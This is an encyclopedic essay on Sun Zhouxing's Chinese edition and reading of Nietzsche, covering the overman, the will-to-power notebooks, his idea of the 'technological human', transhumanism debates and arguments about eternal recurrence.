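# Sun Zhouxing's reading of Nietzsche: the overman, eternal recurrence and the technological human

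## Sun Zhouxing and the Chinese edition of Nietzsche

Sun Zhouxing (孙周兴) is a Chinese philosopher and translator, best known for his Chinese versions of the German philosophers Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) and Martin Heidegger (1889–1976). He was born in 1963, according to the catalogue entry for his Chinese *Also sprach Zarathustra* (2009). He was a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai when Jiang (姜, 2021) wrote about his book on the Anthropocene, the proposed geological age of human influence, in *技术与未来是一道哲学难题*. Zhejiang University now lists him in its School of Philosophy, with German philosophy, art and technology as his fields. Su (苏, 2026) introduces him in a newspaper interview, *来自哲学与艺术的思考*, as head of the university's institute for future philosophy and chief editor of a 30-volume Heidegger and a 14-volume Nietzsche. "Future philosophy" (未来哲学) is Sun's name for a philosophy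 that starts from technology and the human future instead of from inherited metaphysics. He was already moving in this direction by 2019, when Sun (孙, 2019) argued in *马克思的技术批判与未来社会* that modern technology is remaking the human body and mind and will soon produce a new form of humanity. Nietzsche had used a similar phrase in the subtitle of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), "Prelude to a Philosophy of the Future", and the Chinese subtitle cited by Zhang (张, 2018) in *尼采的面具* contains the same four characters.

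### Nietzsche's basic concepts

The metaphysics Nietzsche attacks holds that a true, unchanging world stands behind the changing world of the senses and ranks above it. He tells its history on a single page of *Twilight of the Idols* (1889), "How the 'True World' Finally Became a Fable". At first the wise and virtuous can live in the true world. Christianity then promises it for later, and Kant makes it unknowable but still binding. In the end people drop it as useless, and the "merely apparent" world goes with it, since the two made sense only as a pair. Wang (汪) points out in *尼采如何对待启蒙？* that the gap between the two worlds is narrow at the start of this history, because both still belong to this life, though different people live in them.

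The death of God is the religious side of the same collapse. In section 125 of *The Gay Science* (1882), a madman announces it in a marketplace to unbelievers, who laugh at him. Nietzsche later explained in section 343 that belief in the Christian God is no longer credible, and that all European morality, which grew up on that belief, must now give way too.

The result is nihilism, the condition in which the highest values lose their force and no goal replaces them. Nietzsche's shortest definition, in a notebook from autumn 1887, is that the aim is missing and the question "why?" has no answer.

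Will to power is Nietzsche's term for the striving he finds in all living things to grow, command and overcome resistance. Survival is only one of its results. His main published statement of the idea is the chapter "On Self-Overcoming" in Part Two of the philosophical tale *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883–85). In section 36 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, he extends it to the whole world, but only as a hypothesis.

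Nietzsche introduces the overman and the last man together in sections 3 to 5 of Zarathustra's Prologue. Zarathustra comes down from his mountain and tells a crowd that humanity is something to overcome, a bridge on the way to the overman, and that the overman should be the meaning of the earth. When nobody listens, he describes the opposite, the last man, who wants comfort and health, treats work as a pastime and believes he has invented happiness, and the crowd asks for the last man. An essay on the last man, published in Wenhui Bao in August 2020 for the 120th anniversary of Nietzsche's death, explains the pair through the death of God. In its account, Europeans had placed the human being between the animal and God. The death of God removed the upper end of that scale, and Zarathustra offers a new one that lies in the future. The essay quotes Sun's translation throughout, adjusting the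 wording slightly in one place.

Eternal recurrence is the thought that one's life repeats without end, with every pain and every joy in the same order. Nietzsche presents it as a test in section 341 of *The Gay Science*, where a demon tells you this in your loneliest hour, and you either curse him or find that you have never heard anything more divine. The idea appears again in Part Three of *Zarathustra*, in "On the Vision and the Riddle" and "The Convalescent". In his autobiography, *Ecce Homo*, Nietzsche calls it the basic conception of *Zarathustra*.

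### The edition

Nietzsche collapsed in January 1889 and never worked again. He left a large body of notebooks, which his sister Elisabeth Förster-Nietzsche controlled, and the German editions that followed were inconsistent with one another. Stanford University Press' *The Complete Works of Friedrich Nietzsche* recounts that in 1961 two Italian scholars, Giorgio Colli and his former student Mazzino Montinari, decided that a new edition, made directly from the notebooks in Weimar, was needed. German volumes began to appear in 1967. The decision to issue a cheaper "student edition" in 15 volumes followed in 1980, and scholars cite that edition by its German initials, KSA.

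Sun's edition is a translation of the KSA. Huang's *Die gegenwärtige Nietzsche-Forschung in China* (2015), a report for the yearbook *Nietzsche-Studien*, gives the best account of it. By Huang's count, Chinese readers had seven translations of *Zarathustra* by 2000, but most twentieth-century translations of Nietzsche relied on outdated German texts. Three rival series then began, all based on the KSA. Sun edits one for the Commercial Press in Beijing. The philosopher Liu Xiaofeng (刘小枫) edits another, with commentary, for East China Normal University Press. Yang Hengda (杨恒达) edits the third for Renmin University's press, and this series is to include the letters and run to 22 volumes. The translators usually print the German page numbers, so readers can quickly check a Chinese sentence against the original.

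Volume 14 of the German set contains only commentary. Sun's edition prints these notes at the foot of the pages they concern, which probably explains why 15 German volumes become 14 Chinese ones. Each Chinese volume also has an afterword on its contents and the state of the text. By 2015 three volumes had appeared, all translated by Sun himself: *Zarathustra* (volume 4) and the late notebooks (volumes 12 and 13). Later descriptions such as Su's give the total of 14 but don't list the finished volumes.

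Sun came to this work through Heidegger, who lectured on Nietzsche for years. In the afterword to volume 13, which Huang cites, Sun writes that his interest in Heidegger shaped his interest in Nietzsche, and that publishing his translation of Heidegger's *Nietzsche* (2002) led him to take on Nietzsche's complete works. The late notebooks, which Heidegger relied on most, were among the first volumes to appear.

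Huang criticizes the commentary in Liu's series for mixing scholarly notes on the text with explanations that a German publisher meant for general readers. Huang makes no such complaint about Sun's series. The objection to Sun's volumes comes from Liu and concerns the order of the notes.

### The notebooks and the title "The Will to Power"

Nietzsche planned a book called *The Will to Power* but did not write it. He announced it in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), repeatedly outlined it, and dropped it around the end of August 1888 for another project, the "Revaluation of All Values". After his collapse, his sister and her helpers selected notes from his notebooks, sorted them by theme and published them under the abandoned title, first in 1901 and then in 1906 in a much larger version with 1,067 numbered sections. Cambridge University Press, introducing its own selection from the late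 notebooks, describes the compilation as "textually inaccurate and substantively misleading".

In 2009 the Commercial Press issued a book by Sun with the same title, *权力意志*, but quite different contents. According to the library record of Nietzsche (2009), it contains all the fragments from autumn 1885 to the beginning of 1889 in order of date. Volumes 12 and 13 of the KSA cover the same period.

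The order of Nietzsche's notes affects their meaning, as one sketch shows. On 10 June 1887, at Lenzerheide in Switzerland, he wrote sixteen short numbered paragraphs under the heading "European nihilism" (note 5[71] in the KSA). The third paragraph ends with the remark that "God" is far too extreme a hypothesis. The fourth, which begins with "But", replies that when an extreme position falls, the opposite extreme replaces it, not a moderate view. People who once found a purpose in everything now find none in anything. Two paragraphs later, Nietzsche describes the most extreme form of nihilism as existence without meaning or goal, returning for ever. The compilers of 1906 cut the sketch into four pieces and numbered them 4, 5, 114 and 55, so the reply begins 59 sections before the remark it answers. A reader of the compilation finds the passage on recurrence without the argument that leads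 to it. In the dated order, Nietzsche is plainly asking what becomes of people who lose a belief as strong as the belief in God, and recurrence enters as part of his answer.

When the notes are printed in order of date, though, the reader meets outlines, second attempts, abandoned drafts and excerpts from other people's books in the same type, with no indication of which ones Nietzsche would have stood by. Huang reports that Liu Xiaofeng objects to the KSA for this reason, because it lines up every late note without distinction and fails to bring out the core of the philosophy. Liu prefers the selection that Friedrich Würzbach arranged by theme in 1940, which Liu's series published in Chinese in 2013. In support, he can cite Nietzsche's 1884 letter telling his friend Malwida von Meysenbug that he had built only the entrance hall of his philosophy and must go on to the main building. But the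 letter gives no plan of the main building, so Würzbach's arrangement is his own guess. Sun's volumes leave the guessing to readers, which is harder for them but more honest about what survives.

The famous title undermines this, because anyone who buys a book called *The Will to Power* with Nietzsche's name on the cover will expect a work by Nietzsche. The summary in the library record encourages the mistake. Its first sentence correctly describes the fragments and their order, but the next presents the book as one of Nietzsche's principal works, setting out his doctrines of the will to power and the overman. According to the record, the volume also includes the contents of the older compilations, but some are missing because the compilers also used earlier notebooks. The best-known passage of the old book is its closing section, 1067, which claims that the world is will to power "and nothing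 besides". It dates from June or July 1885, a few months before Sun's volume begins.

A likely reason for keeping the title is that readers knew it, especially those who came to Nietzsche through Heidegger, who constantly referred to *The Will to Power*. In the collected edition Sun used a neutral title, and volume 13 appeared in 2010 as posthumous fragments of 1887 to 1889.

### The word for overman

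Chinese writers translate *Übermensch* as 超人 (*chaoren*), from 超, to go beyond or surpass, and 人, a human being. The second character fits well because, like the German *Mensch*, it is gender-neutral. The English "overman" loses this neutrality, which Parkes (2005) tries to keep by using "Overhuman" in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*.

The first character, 超, is less exact. Nietzsche plays on the German prefix *über*, which means "over" or "across". The *Übermensch* appears where people overcome themselves (*überwinden*), and a human being is a crossing-over (*Übergang*) and also a going-under (*Untergang*). Chinese can keep some of this wordplay. In the version of the Prologue that Fortune China (2023) quotes, the human being is something that will be surpassed (超越), a word that begins with the same character as 超人, the overman. In the lines that Wenhui Bao takes from Sun's translation, however,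 crossing-over becomes 过渡 and going-under becomes 没落, two ordinary words with no audible link to 超人 or to each other. The Chinese therefore shifts the overman's emphasis slightly, from someone who has crossed over towards someone who stands above others.

超人 is also the Chinese name of the comic-book hero Superman. A Fortune China article moves from Zarathustra to Superman to the entrepreneur Elon Musk, whom it describes as a 超人类主义者, a transhumanist. Hu (2023), in *超人類、後人類與人的可能異化*, uses the same Chinese term for transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings by technical means. Hu also quotes a Chinese translation of Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958) in which scientists hope to produce 超人 under the microscope, where Arendt's English has "superior human beings". The Chinese term for superintelligence, machine intelligence far beyond the human level, is 超人工智能, which also begins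 with the characters 超人.

The resemblance is grammatically accidental. Transhumanism divides into 超 (beyond), 人类 (humankind) and 主义 (-ism), and superintelligence into 超 and 人工智能 (artificial intelligence). In the second term, 人 belongs to 人工, "artificial", and does not combine with 超 to form 超人, "overman". When Sun explains the three grades of AI in Jiang's report, with superintelligence as the highest, he does not connect the term with Nietzsche, so the link is an observation about the Chinese language and not his argument. Still, because of the resemblance, a Chinese listener who hears of the overman and transhumanism in the same lecture will connect them more easily than a German listener would.

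### Earlier Chinese readings

The overman dominated Nietzsche's reception in China from the start. Wenhui Bao names Liang Qichao, Wang Guowei and Lu Xun among the writers who introduced Nietzsche in the first years of the twentieth century, all of whom concentrated on the overman. They were concerned with the condition of China. Li Shicen (李石岑), who published an introduction to the "philosophy of the overman" in 1931, wrote that Nietzsche had created it because humanity was too listless, too cheap, too given to empty ideals and too fond of ease. He said he was presenting it because the Chinese nation had the same faults.

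Lu Xun (鲁迅), the most influential Chinese writer of the period, was more sceptical and read Nietzsche through the theory of evolution. He thought the overman too remote to take literally. But judging by the existing human races, he felt sure that nobler and more nearly perfect people would appear one day, and that today's humans would then have to be relabelled "ape-like people", one step above the apes. The study *Lu Xun–Huxley–Nietzsche* treats Nietzsche and evolutionary theory as incompatible and sees Lu Xun's failed attempt to join them as the driving force of his fiction. Nietzsche would have agreed that they are incompatible. In *Ecce Homo* he mocks the scholars who suspected him of Darwinism because of the word "overman". The evolutionary reading has lasted nonetheless, and the library record of Sun's 2009 volume still derives the will to power from the "struggle for existence".

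Liu Xiaofeng broke with this line in 2000. In *尼采的微言大义*, Liu (刘) proposes that Zarathustra's speeches may be lies with an occasional truth among them, and that Nietzsche's real problem was whether a philosopher can safely tell the people what he knows. Liu takes the method from Leo Strauss, a German-American political philosopher who taught readers to look for hidden doctrines in the classics. He adds a Chinese parallel, the reformer Kang Youwei, who withheld most of his utopian *Book of Great Unity* from publication during his lifetime. Huang answers that Nietzsche's own remarks on this, in section 30 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, describe two kinds of reader who understand one teaching differently, not an author who hides one teaching beneath another. That seems the better reading of the passage, and it removes one of the main supports of Liu's approach, though it cannot show that Nietzsche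 never hid his views.

Sun has also written about this history, in a chapter on Nietzsche and enlightenment in China in Feger and Romero Contreras's *Nietzsche und die Aufklärung*, but it is not his main interest. Huang counts him among the interpreters who follow Heidegger and think Nietzsche spent his life building an ontology, a theory of what it is for anything to be.

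## The end of metaphysics, the overman and the technological human

Sun bases his account of the human future on a contrast between two kinds of humanity. The natural human (自然人类) is humanity as formed by biological reproduction, bodily labour and inherited culture. The technological human (技术人类) is humanity whose body and mind technology is now altering, chiefly through biotechnology and AI. In this account, Nietzsche is the thinker who saw that the values of the natural human were failing. The four-step argument presented here is a reconstruction from claims Sun makes in different places.

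1. Metaphysics and religion gave the natural human its values. Sun says this in an interview that 新浪网 reposted in 2026 as *人类被AI取代的未来，还远吗？*, and which probably dates from about 2024, since he treats ChatGPT and the video generator Sora as new. Natural humans, he says there, made up the idea of a single absolute truth, mainly by means of traditional philosophy and religion.
2. Nietzsche announced the collapse of these values. Sun treats it as complete. Su reports his view that traditional metaphysics has ended and that philosophy must start again from technology, the digital and the Anthropocene.
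3. Technology now carries the collapse out. In the 新浪网 interview Sun says that AI and other new technologies have weakened the values of the past 2,500 years and will go on weakening them. His 2019 article on Marx adds that AI and biotechnology are making the human body and mind less natural at the same time.
4. A new kind of human follows. Sun expects natural human powers to sink into what Nietzsche called decadence, while people lead a double life, embodied and digital.

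Nietzsche supports the first two claims on a smaller scale, since he wrote about European morality and the Christian God. Sun speaks of everything natural humans have created in 2,500 years, a period that includes Confucius and the Buddha as well as Plato. Nietzsche's argument cannot show whether Chinese values ever depended on a true world behind this one.

The third claim has much less support in Nietzsche, who gives a different cause for the collapse. In section 357 of *The Gay Science* he traces the fall of the Christian God to Christian morality. Centuries of confession, he argues, trained Christians to be so strict about truth that they could finally no longer believe in God. Machines play no part in this explanation. Nietzsche does discuss them in section 278 of *The Wanderer and His Shadow* (1880), where he calls the press, the machine, the railway and the telegraph premises whose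 thousand-year conclusion nobody has yet dared to draw, but he doesn't draw that conclusion himself.

Sun tries to draw it in *人类世的哲学* ("Philosophy of the Anthropocene"), which the Commercial Press published in November 2020. He built the book from talks he had given around the country and revised it during the pandemic, when, as he told Jiang, he was extremely bored at home. His evidence for a new geological age is physical: radioactive traces from bombs and nuclear waste, carbon dioxide from burning fuel, huge quantities of concrete, plastic and aluminium, and nitrogen from fertilizer. (Geologists rejected a proposal to make the Anthropocene an official epoch in 2024, but Sun's argument needs only the changes themselves.)

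Sun then uses money to move from the earth to human beings. Following the sociologist Georg Simmel, he describes metal coins as a virtual form of goods, paper money as a virtual form of coins, and online payment as a virtual form of paper money. In the process, money turns every value into a quantity. Sun asks whether human beings will be next. The example shows how a technique can empty values of meaning without refuting them, as his third step requires. But it is still an analogy, because a person who pays by phone can still believe in God.

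### What Sun takes from Heidegger

The link between the end of metaphysics and technology comes from Heidegger's lectures on Nietzsche, given between 1936 and 1940 and published with related essays in 1961. Heidegger used "metaphysics" to mean the whole tradition, from Plato onwards, of asking what all beings have in common while neglecting to ask what being itself is. On this view, Nietzsche couldn't leave metaphysics just by abolishing the true world and rejecting the belief in two worlds. He reversed Plato by ranking the world of the senses highest, but his will to power was still an answer to the old question of what all beings are. Heidegger thought it was the last answer available, and in this sense he called Nietzsche the thinker who completes metaphysics.

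Heidegger connects the will to power to technology through the idea of value. In a notebook from the winter of 1887–88 (note 11[73] in the KSA), Nietzsche defines values as conditions under which living things preserve and enhance themselves. Heidegger concludes that, for such a will, everything counts only as a means to more power. Descartes had already made the human subject the judge of what is real. In Heidegger's account, the subject now also decides what everything is worth and treats nature as a stock to calculate and use, and technology is the will to power at work on the whole earth.

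Heidegger gave the overman two different places in this history. In 1940 he identified the overman with a new humanity that the modern "machine economy" requires, one that lets the essence of technology dominate it completely so that it can direct the machines. In *What Is Called Thinking?*, lectures from 1951–52, he asked whether present-day people are fit to rule the earth, and described an overman who is simpler, quieter and slower to decide. A philosopher trained on Heidegger can therefore find in him both an overman who serves technology and one who might restrain it.

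In *Heidegger On Being and Acting*, Reiner Schürmann warns readers not to take Heidegger's reading as an account of Nietzsche. He argues that when Heidegger adopts Nietzsche's basic words, he replaces Nietzsche's own moment with "the contemporary technological moment." Sun makes the same substitution in his third step, where he finds the crisis of belief that Nietzsche described in nineteenth-century Europe continuing in computers and gene editing.

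Two of Sun's remarks to 新浪网 also sound Heideggerian. He calls technology humanity's settled fate, which no power can now resist, and he advises people to relax, adding in English "let be". "Letting-be" is the usual translation of *Gelassenheit*, Heidegger's word for using technical things without depending on them. Nietzsche's Zarathustra gives no such advice. The forecast is Sun's own. He constantly predicts what machines will do to the body, which Heidegger did not do, insisting that the essence of technology is nothing technical. Sun's first two steps rest mainly on Nietzsche and the third on Heidegger, while the fourth is a claim about the world that neither philosopher's work can prove.

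### Is the technological human the overman?

If Sun's technological human is the overman, then Nietzsche looked forward to the change that Sun predicts. But the overman may instead be a counterweight to the technological human, in which case Nietzsche gives a reason to resist part of that change. The Prologue to *Zarathustra* has some support for both views.

In section 3 Zarathustra says that all beings so far have created something beyond themselves, and that humans will be to the overman what the ape is to humans. In section 4 he praises the person who "works and invents" to build a house for the overman and to prepare earth, animals and plants for him. Readers who take the overman to be a redesigned human being can cite these lines. On this view, gene editing is another way of working toward the overman, and the natural human goes under, as Zarathustra said it should.

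Section 3 also contains the command "remain faithful to the earth" and a warning against people who preach otherworldly hopes. Zarathustra explains his objection to them by saying that the soul once despised the body, wanted it thin and starved, and hoped in this way to escape from it and from the earth. If the overman is a counterweight, this passage is an argument against any plan to leave the body behind and live as data, because such a plan repeats the old contempt for the body with newer technology. It is a less clear argument against gene editing, because changing the body this way does not involve despising it.

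The last man of section 5 then takes the place that the technological human seemed to occupy. He has left the regions where life was hard, takes a little poison now and then for pleasant dreams, and "lives longest". The Wenhui Bao essayist points out that last men have to invent their happiness because nature doesn't provide it, and need cleverness and technical means to maintain it. He adds that the last man is a way of life and need not be the last person alive, although Nietzsche's earlier notes imagine a final human sitting on a desert earth. Technology can therefore produce any number of last men without ending humanity.

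Sun's statements about AI fit the counterweight better. In describing to 新浪网 what technology does to natural human powers, he uses Nietzsche's term for decline, "decadence". Jiang reports that Sun said, in the talks behind his Anthropocene book, that humans who reached immortality through AI would in effect have died out. If Sun took the technological human for the overman, he would not describe its success in those words. The title of his essay *末人、超人与未来人* ("Last Man, Overman and Future Human") also supports this, since it lists the future human separately from Nietzsche's last man and overman.

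Sun has also begun to look for what machines cannot take over. *孙周兴：什么是AI最后的剩余？* (孙, 李 and 王奚, 2026) reports that, at a philosophy conference at Fudan University, he used the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis's distinction between "Shannon information", which digital machines can store and calculate, and "Gödel information", which belongs to continuous biochemical processes in living bodies. Sun counts art and philosophy as examples of Gödel information, and he called the distinction science's most favourable defence of the natural human.

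But the natural human is not the overman either. Zarathustra values human beings as a bridge and would not want to preserve them as they are. Sun's defence of bodily experience therefore fits the Prologue's command to be faithful to the earth, but conflicts with the claim just before it that humanity is something to overcome. To make the overman a counterweight, Sun would need a third figure, neither the natural human unchanged nor the technological human as it is now developing.

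Nietzsche sketched such a figure in a note from autumn 1887 (10[17]), which Sun has translated. Nietzsche writes that the economy is using people up ever more efficiently and fitting them into an ever tighter "machinery" of interests and services. This calls for a countermovement, a surplus of stronger people whom the machinery does not absorb and whose type he calls the "overman". The note is the best evidence in Nietzsche for a counterweight, but it also has an ugly side that Sun would have to reject or explain. The higher type depends on the machinery and doesn't free anyone from it, and his existence is supposed to give everyone else's exploitation a purpose.

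Being faithful to the earth may also include more for Sun than it did for Nietzsche. In a discussion that the Berggruen Institute presents in *Rupture and Reconstruction*, Sun and the historian of science Wu Guosheng weighed "venturing into the cosmos" against "dwelling on Earth", and Sun criticized the effects of Anthropocene technologies on civilization. Zarathustra contrasts the earth with heaven, so he would not object to a colony on Mars in itself. The idea of the planet as a home that technology endangers comes from Heidegger and modern ecology.

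### Marx's forecast

In his 2019 article, Sun makes almost the same forecast through Karl Marx. He treats Marx as a founder of the philosophy of technology and argues that Marx's attack on capitalism, through the idea of alienated labour, is essentially connected with his critique of machines. Alienated labour is work in which someone else owns the product and controls the process, so that workers no longer recognize themselves in it. Sun then suggests that the coming form of humanity and its civilization may be close to Marx's ideal society. This forecast does not depend on Nietzsche, whom the article's summary does not mention.

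Nietzsche adds a doubt about whether the forecast is desirable. In *The German Ideology*, Marx and Engels imagine a society where a person can hunt in the morning, fish in the afternoon and criticize after dinner without being tied to any of these occupations. The last man, who works as a pastime, lives rather like this. Nobody around him is rich or poor any more, because both are too burdensome, so a society could meet many of Marx's conditions and still consist entirely of last men.

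Marx would answer that free activity develops human abilities, while the last man has let his wither. That is a fair reply, but it shows that one also has to ask what people become after forced labour ends. Sun now asks this himself. He told Su in November 2026 that AI will surpass humans completely unless they decide to stop it, that this can be seen as a "liberation", and that the problem is what to do once it has happened. Zarathustra raises the same problem in "On the Way of the Creator", where he asks "free for what?" and dismisses the question of what a person is free from. Sun doesn't quote the line, but it describes the change in his thinking between 2019 and 2026 quite well.

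### The dispute over Nietzsche and transhumanism

Philosophers outside China have argued about much the same question under the heading of transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley, whom Manuel Knoll quotes, used the word for "man remaining man, but transcending himself" by realizing new possibilities of human nature. Later transhumanists put their hopes in genetics, drugs and computers. Nick Bostrom, one of the best known, wrote in 2005 that Nietzsche's idea resembled transhumanism only superficially, because Nietzsche was thinking of personal growth and cultural refinement in exceptional individuals.

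Stefan Lorenz Sorgner replied in 2009 that the similarity is fundamental. Nietzsche and the transhumanists both deny that human nature is fixed, expect values to change with it, and want human beings to go beyond their present limits. Sorgner also compares genetic enhancement with education, because in both cases parents shape a child who has not agreed to it. Paul Loeb agrees that Nietzsche is an ally of the transhumanists, but thinks they must then accept eternal recurrence too, which most of them ignore.

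Knoll argues against Sorgner that the overman is not a new species, and *The Antichrist* (written in 1888) supports Knoll. In section 3, Nietzsche says that his problem is not what should follow humanity in the sequence of species, but what type of human being people should want and breed. In section 4, he adds that higher types have already appeared by luck in many cultures, and that they are a kind of overman compared with humanity as a whole. Technology did not produce these types, but the word "breed" still leaves more room for Sorgner's genetics than Knoll's conclusion suggests.

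Sun could accept Knoll's point without changing his forecast, since his new kind of human does not have to be the overman. He could answer Sorgner by pointing to the decline of natural human powers. If people grow weaker as their phones and algorithms grow stronger, they have not gone beyond themselves, even if they can do more with their phones. Sun doesn't direct this argument at Sorgner, and it works better against digital aids than against genetic changes that would strengthen the body.

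In *Nietzsche's Post-Human Imperative*, Babette Babich discusses Nietzsche's description of the human being as the animal that is not yet determined. She takes this to mean that people are always ahead of themselves, and says it also makes them religious animals, able to hold on blindly to their beliefs. Her subtitle calls transhumanism an "all-too-human" dream. Nietzsche's description raises a difficulty for Sun as well, because a creature without a finished nature has no natural state to lose. Sun could reply that his natural human is a product of history, not a fixed essence. His description of the phone as an important part of the body suggests this, but it also makes it hard to say when the natural human ended.

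In *Last Man or Overman?*, Michael Zimmerman (2011) asks which of Zarathustra's two figures would emerge if machines soon far exceeded human intelligence, as Ray Kurzweil predicts. This question is better than asking whether Nietzsche's thought is akin to transhumanism, because the same technology might serve either figure. A gene therapy that spares people all effort suits the last man, while one that lets them attempt harder things might suit the overman. Sun's account would benefit from this distinction, because he tends to treat technology as one force with one direction.

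Some Chinese critics reject transhumanism as a new metaphysics of the subject. In their view, it only seems to leave the old human being behind, because it keeps the sovereign subject of modern philosophy and makes the body one more object for that subject to control. Sun's remarks to 新浪网 differ from this argument, although it follows Heidegger closely and one would expect him to agree with it. He says that technology now looks like a system that runs by itself, and he answers "yes and no" to the question of whether Elon Musk or Bill Gates is driving it. When the interviewer asks about artists who sue over stolen styles, he says they may not find a subject to sue, or that the subject has become too strong, "a true universal subject". He is talking about copyright, but on this view the humans who set out to master their bodies have lost control to the system. The metaphysics of the subject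 survives with the system as its new subject, which ought to worry someone who holds that metaphysics has ended.

Liu Senlin (刘森林, 2020), a philosopher at Shandong University, describes a different overman in *何为尼采"虚无主义"的隐微义*, which asks whether Nietzsche secretly taught that everything is empty. Liu considers three figures who might think so: a god looking down from the height of the cosmos, an overman who has exhausted every possibility, and an overman like Dostoevsky's Raskolnikov, who feels entitled to use other people as material and even to kill them. He dismisses all three because Nietzsche starts from real individuals and what they can do. For Liu, the overman is a wise person who takes on great tasks and leaves ordinary people room for their own ways of thinking and acting. Section 57 of *The Antichrist*, where Nietzsche says the exceptional person has a duty to treat the mediocre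 more gently than himself, supports this reading much more than the 1887 note about the machinery does.

Liu's reading challenges any account in which a superior kind of human simply replaces the present one. Sun's own answer is to spread the responsibility. In the 新浪网 interview, he says that every citizen has a duty to speak about technology and its consequences, because phones and computers have made even the newest developments public knowledge. This is more democratic than anything Nietzsche proposed, but it places a heavy responsibility on people whose natural powers, according to Sun, are in decline.

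The literary scholar Stefan Herbrechter, whose book the website Critical Posthumanism draws on, finds two Nietzsches in this field, a critic who breaks up old knowledge and accepts no final truth, and a prophet whose overman seems to foreshadow the enhanced human. Sun relies on the critic when he calls absolute truth an invention. He needs the prophet much less, because he bases his forecast on technology and can reach it through Marx.

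## Eternal recurrence and a much longer life

Eternal recurrence tests whether a person wants a life exactly as it is, with no extra years in which to improve it. The thought therefore bears on extending life by technical means, though Nietzsche did not write about that. Pearson (2007), in *The greatest weight*, retells Nietzsche's account of how the idea came to him in August 1881, when he stopped at a pyramid-shaped block of stone while walking beside the lake of Silvaplana in the Swiss Alps. He noted it on a sheet of paper with the words "6000 feet beyond man and time".

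### The demon and the gateway

Nietzsche published the thought a year later in section 341 of *The Gay Science*, under the heading "The greatest weight". A demon announces that everything in the listener's life will return, even the spider, the moonlight between the trees and the demon's visit. The demon gives no proof, and the listener doesn't ask for any. Nietzsche then says that if the thought took hold of someone, it would change or perhaps crush them, because they would have to ask of everything they did whether they wanted it again countless times.

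*Zarathustra* comes closer to an argument. In "On the Vision and the Riddle", Zarathustra climbs a mountain path with the spirit of gravity, half dwarf and half mole, on his shoulder. They stop at a gateway with "Moment" written above it. Two lanes meet there, one running back for an eternity and the other forward, and Zarathustra asks whether they contradict each other for ever. The dwarf answers contemptuously that all truth is crooked and time itself is a circle. Zarathustra angrily tells him not to make it so easy for himself. He then reasons that if an eternity has already passed, whatever can happen must have happened before, including this gateway and the two of them whispering in front of it. He adds that since all things are knotted together, this moment must draw after it everything to come, including itself.

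After this, Zarathustra finds a young shepherd choking on a black snake that has crawled into his throat. Zarathustra shouts at him to bite off its head, and the shepherd bites, spits out the head and jumps up laughing. Later, in "The Convalescent", Zarathustra explains that the snake that choked him was disgust at the thought that the small human being, who closely resembles the last man, also returns eternally.

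*Nietzschean Narratives* points out that Zarathustra is supposedly the teacher of the doctrine, but his animals are the ones who state it explicitly. He calls them buffoons and barrel organs for it. Hennig (2021), in *Eternal Return, Non-Temporal*, takes this as a clue that the animals, like the dwarf, trivialize the thought by turning it into a statement about time. He argues that such a statement fails anyway. If time itself is a circle, each event occupies one place on it and happens only once. Otherwise, a later event may exactly resemble an earlier one, but it is not the same event in any interesting sense.

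The second half of this dilemma is weaker than the first, since a later life exactly like mine would interest me. Jenkins accordingly argues in *Time and Personal Identity in Nietzsche's Theory of Eternal Recurrence* that whether recurrence is possible depends on what makes someone the same person and on what time is. The first half matters for Sun because he speaks of circular time.

### The argument from finite states

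Karlsson observes in *The Eternal Return as Sexual Affirmation* that most interpreters separate two levels of the doctrine, one of which is a hypothesis about the physical universe. Nietzsche tried to prove this hypothesis only in his notebooks. In 1881 (note 11[202] in the KSA) he argued that the total force in the world is limited, so the number of its possible arrangements, however enormous, must be limited too. He returned to the argument in spring 1888 (14[188], from the period covered by Sun's volume 13) and compared existence to a great game of dice.

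In a tidier version of the argument, the world can be in only N different states, and each state completely determines the next. Among any N + 1 successive states, at least two must be the same. Whatever followed the first must also follow the second, so history repeats in a loop from then on. If time also has no beginning, the world has had endless time to enter the loop, and the present is already part of it. Nietzsche adds that every possible combination must occur, but this does not follow, because a world with a hundred possible states might cycle through only three of them for ever.

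The argument's weak point is the step from limited force to a limited number of states. Georg Simmel, the sociologist whose theory of money Sun borrows, showed this with a simple machine in *Schopenhauer and Nietzsche* (1907). Three wheels of equal size turn on one axle, each with a mark on its rim, and the three marks start in a straight line. The second wheel turns twice as fast as the first, and the third turns at 1/π of the first wheel's speed.

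When the first wheel has made t turns, the second has made 2t and the third t/π. The marks return to their starting places only when all three numbers are whole. But if t and t/π were both whole, π would be a ratio of two whole numbers, which is impossible because π is irrational. The marks therefore never return to their starting places. The three marks also never line up elsewhere on the rim, because the first two meet only when t is whole, which is when both are back at the start.

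The marks do come close to realigning. After 22 turns of the first wheel, the third has made about 7.003, which leaves its mark roughly one degree out of place. After 355 turns, the error is less than a hundredth of a degree. Henri Poincaré had proved in 1890 that a large class of mechanical systems will return as near as one likes to almost any starting state. But Nietzsche needs exact repetition, since his demon promises a life with nothing new in it. Simmel's machine has three parts and a limited amount of energy, yet it passes through infinitely many states, because a wheel can stand at any angle. Nietzsche's premises therefore don't imply that the universe must repeat, although it still might.

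Nietzsche's proof fails for the wheels and probably for living bodies, but it works for a machine without intermediate positions. A digital computer with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, so if it runs a fixed program with no outside input, it must eventually repeat itself. Sun has not drawn this conclusion, but it fits the contrast he took from Nicolelis between digital information and the continuous processes of living bodies.

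### Recurrence as a test

The second reading treats recurrence as a test of one's attitude to life, so Simmel's example of the wheels does not count against it. A person can say whether they would want their life again without believing that they will get it. Nietzsche recognized this in 1881, when he wrote in note 11[203] that even the thought of a possibility can shake and transform people. His example was eternal damnation, which had a huge effect on people who had no proof of it. *Nietzsche's Existential Imperative* goes further, holding that the truth of the doctrine is "of little consequence".

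Nietzsche himself did not give up the physical claim so easily. In another note from 1881 (11[163]), he writes that the task is to live so that you must wish to live again, and adds that you will live again in any case. Chen argues in *Reinterpreting the Highest Formula of Affirmation* that the ethical and cosmological versions already stand side by side in Part Three of *Zarathustra*. This describes the texts fairly, but it doesn't make the two versions equally sound, and readers can still use only the ethical version, as a test of how to live.

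There is also a good objection to the test. If I remember nothing of my earlier lives, repetition adds nothing to my experience, so I have no more reason to dread it than to look forward to it. The best reply is that the idea of repetition is a way of examining this life. It removes the hope that something later, whether heaven or a better year, will make up for what is wrong now. Someone who can bear the present only because of what they expect later will react badly to the demon, and will learn something from that reaction.

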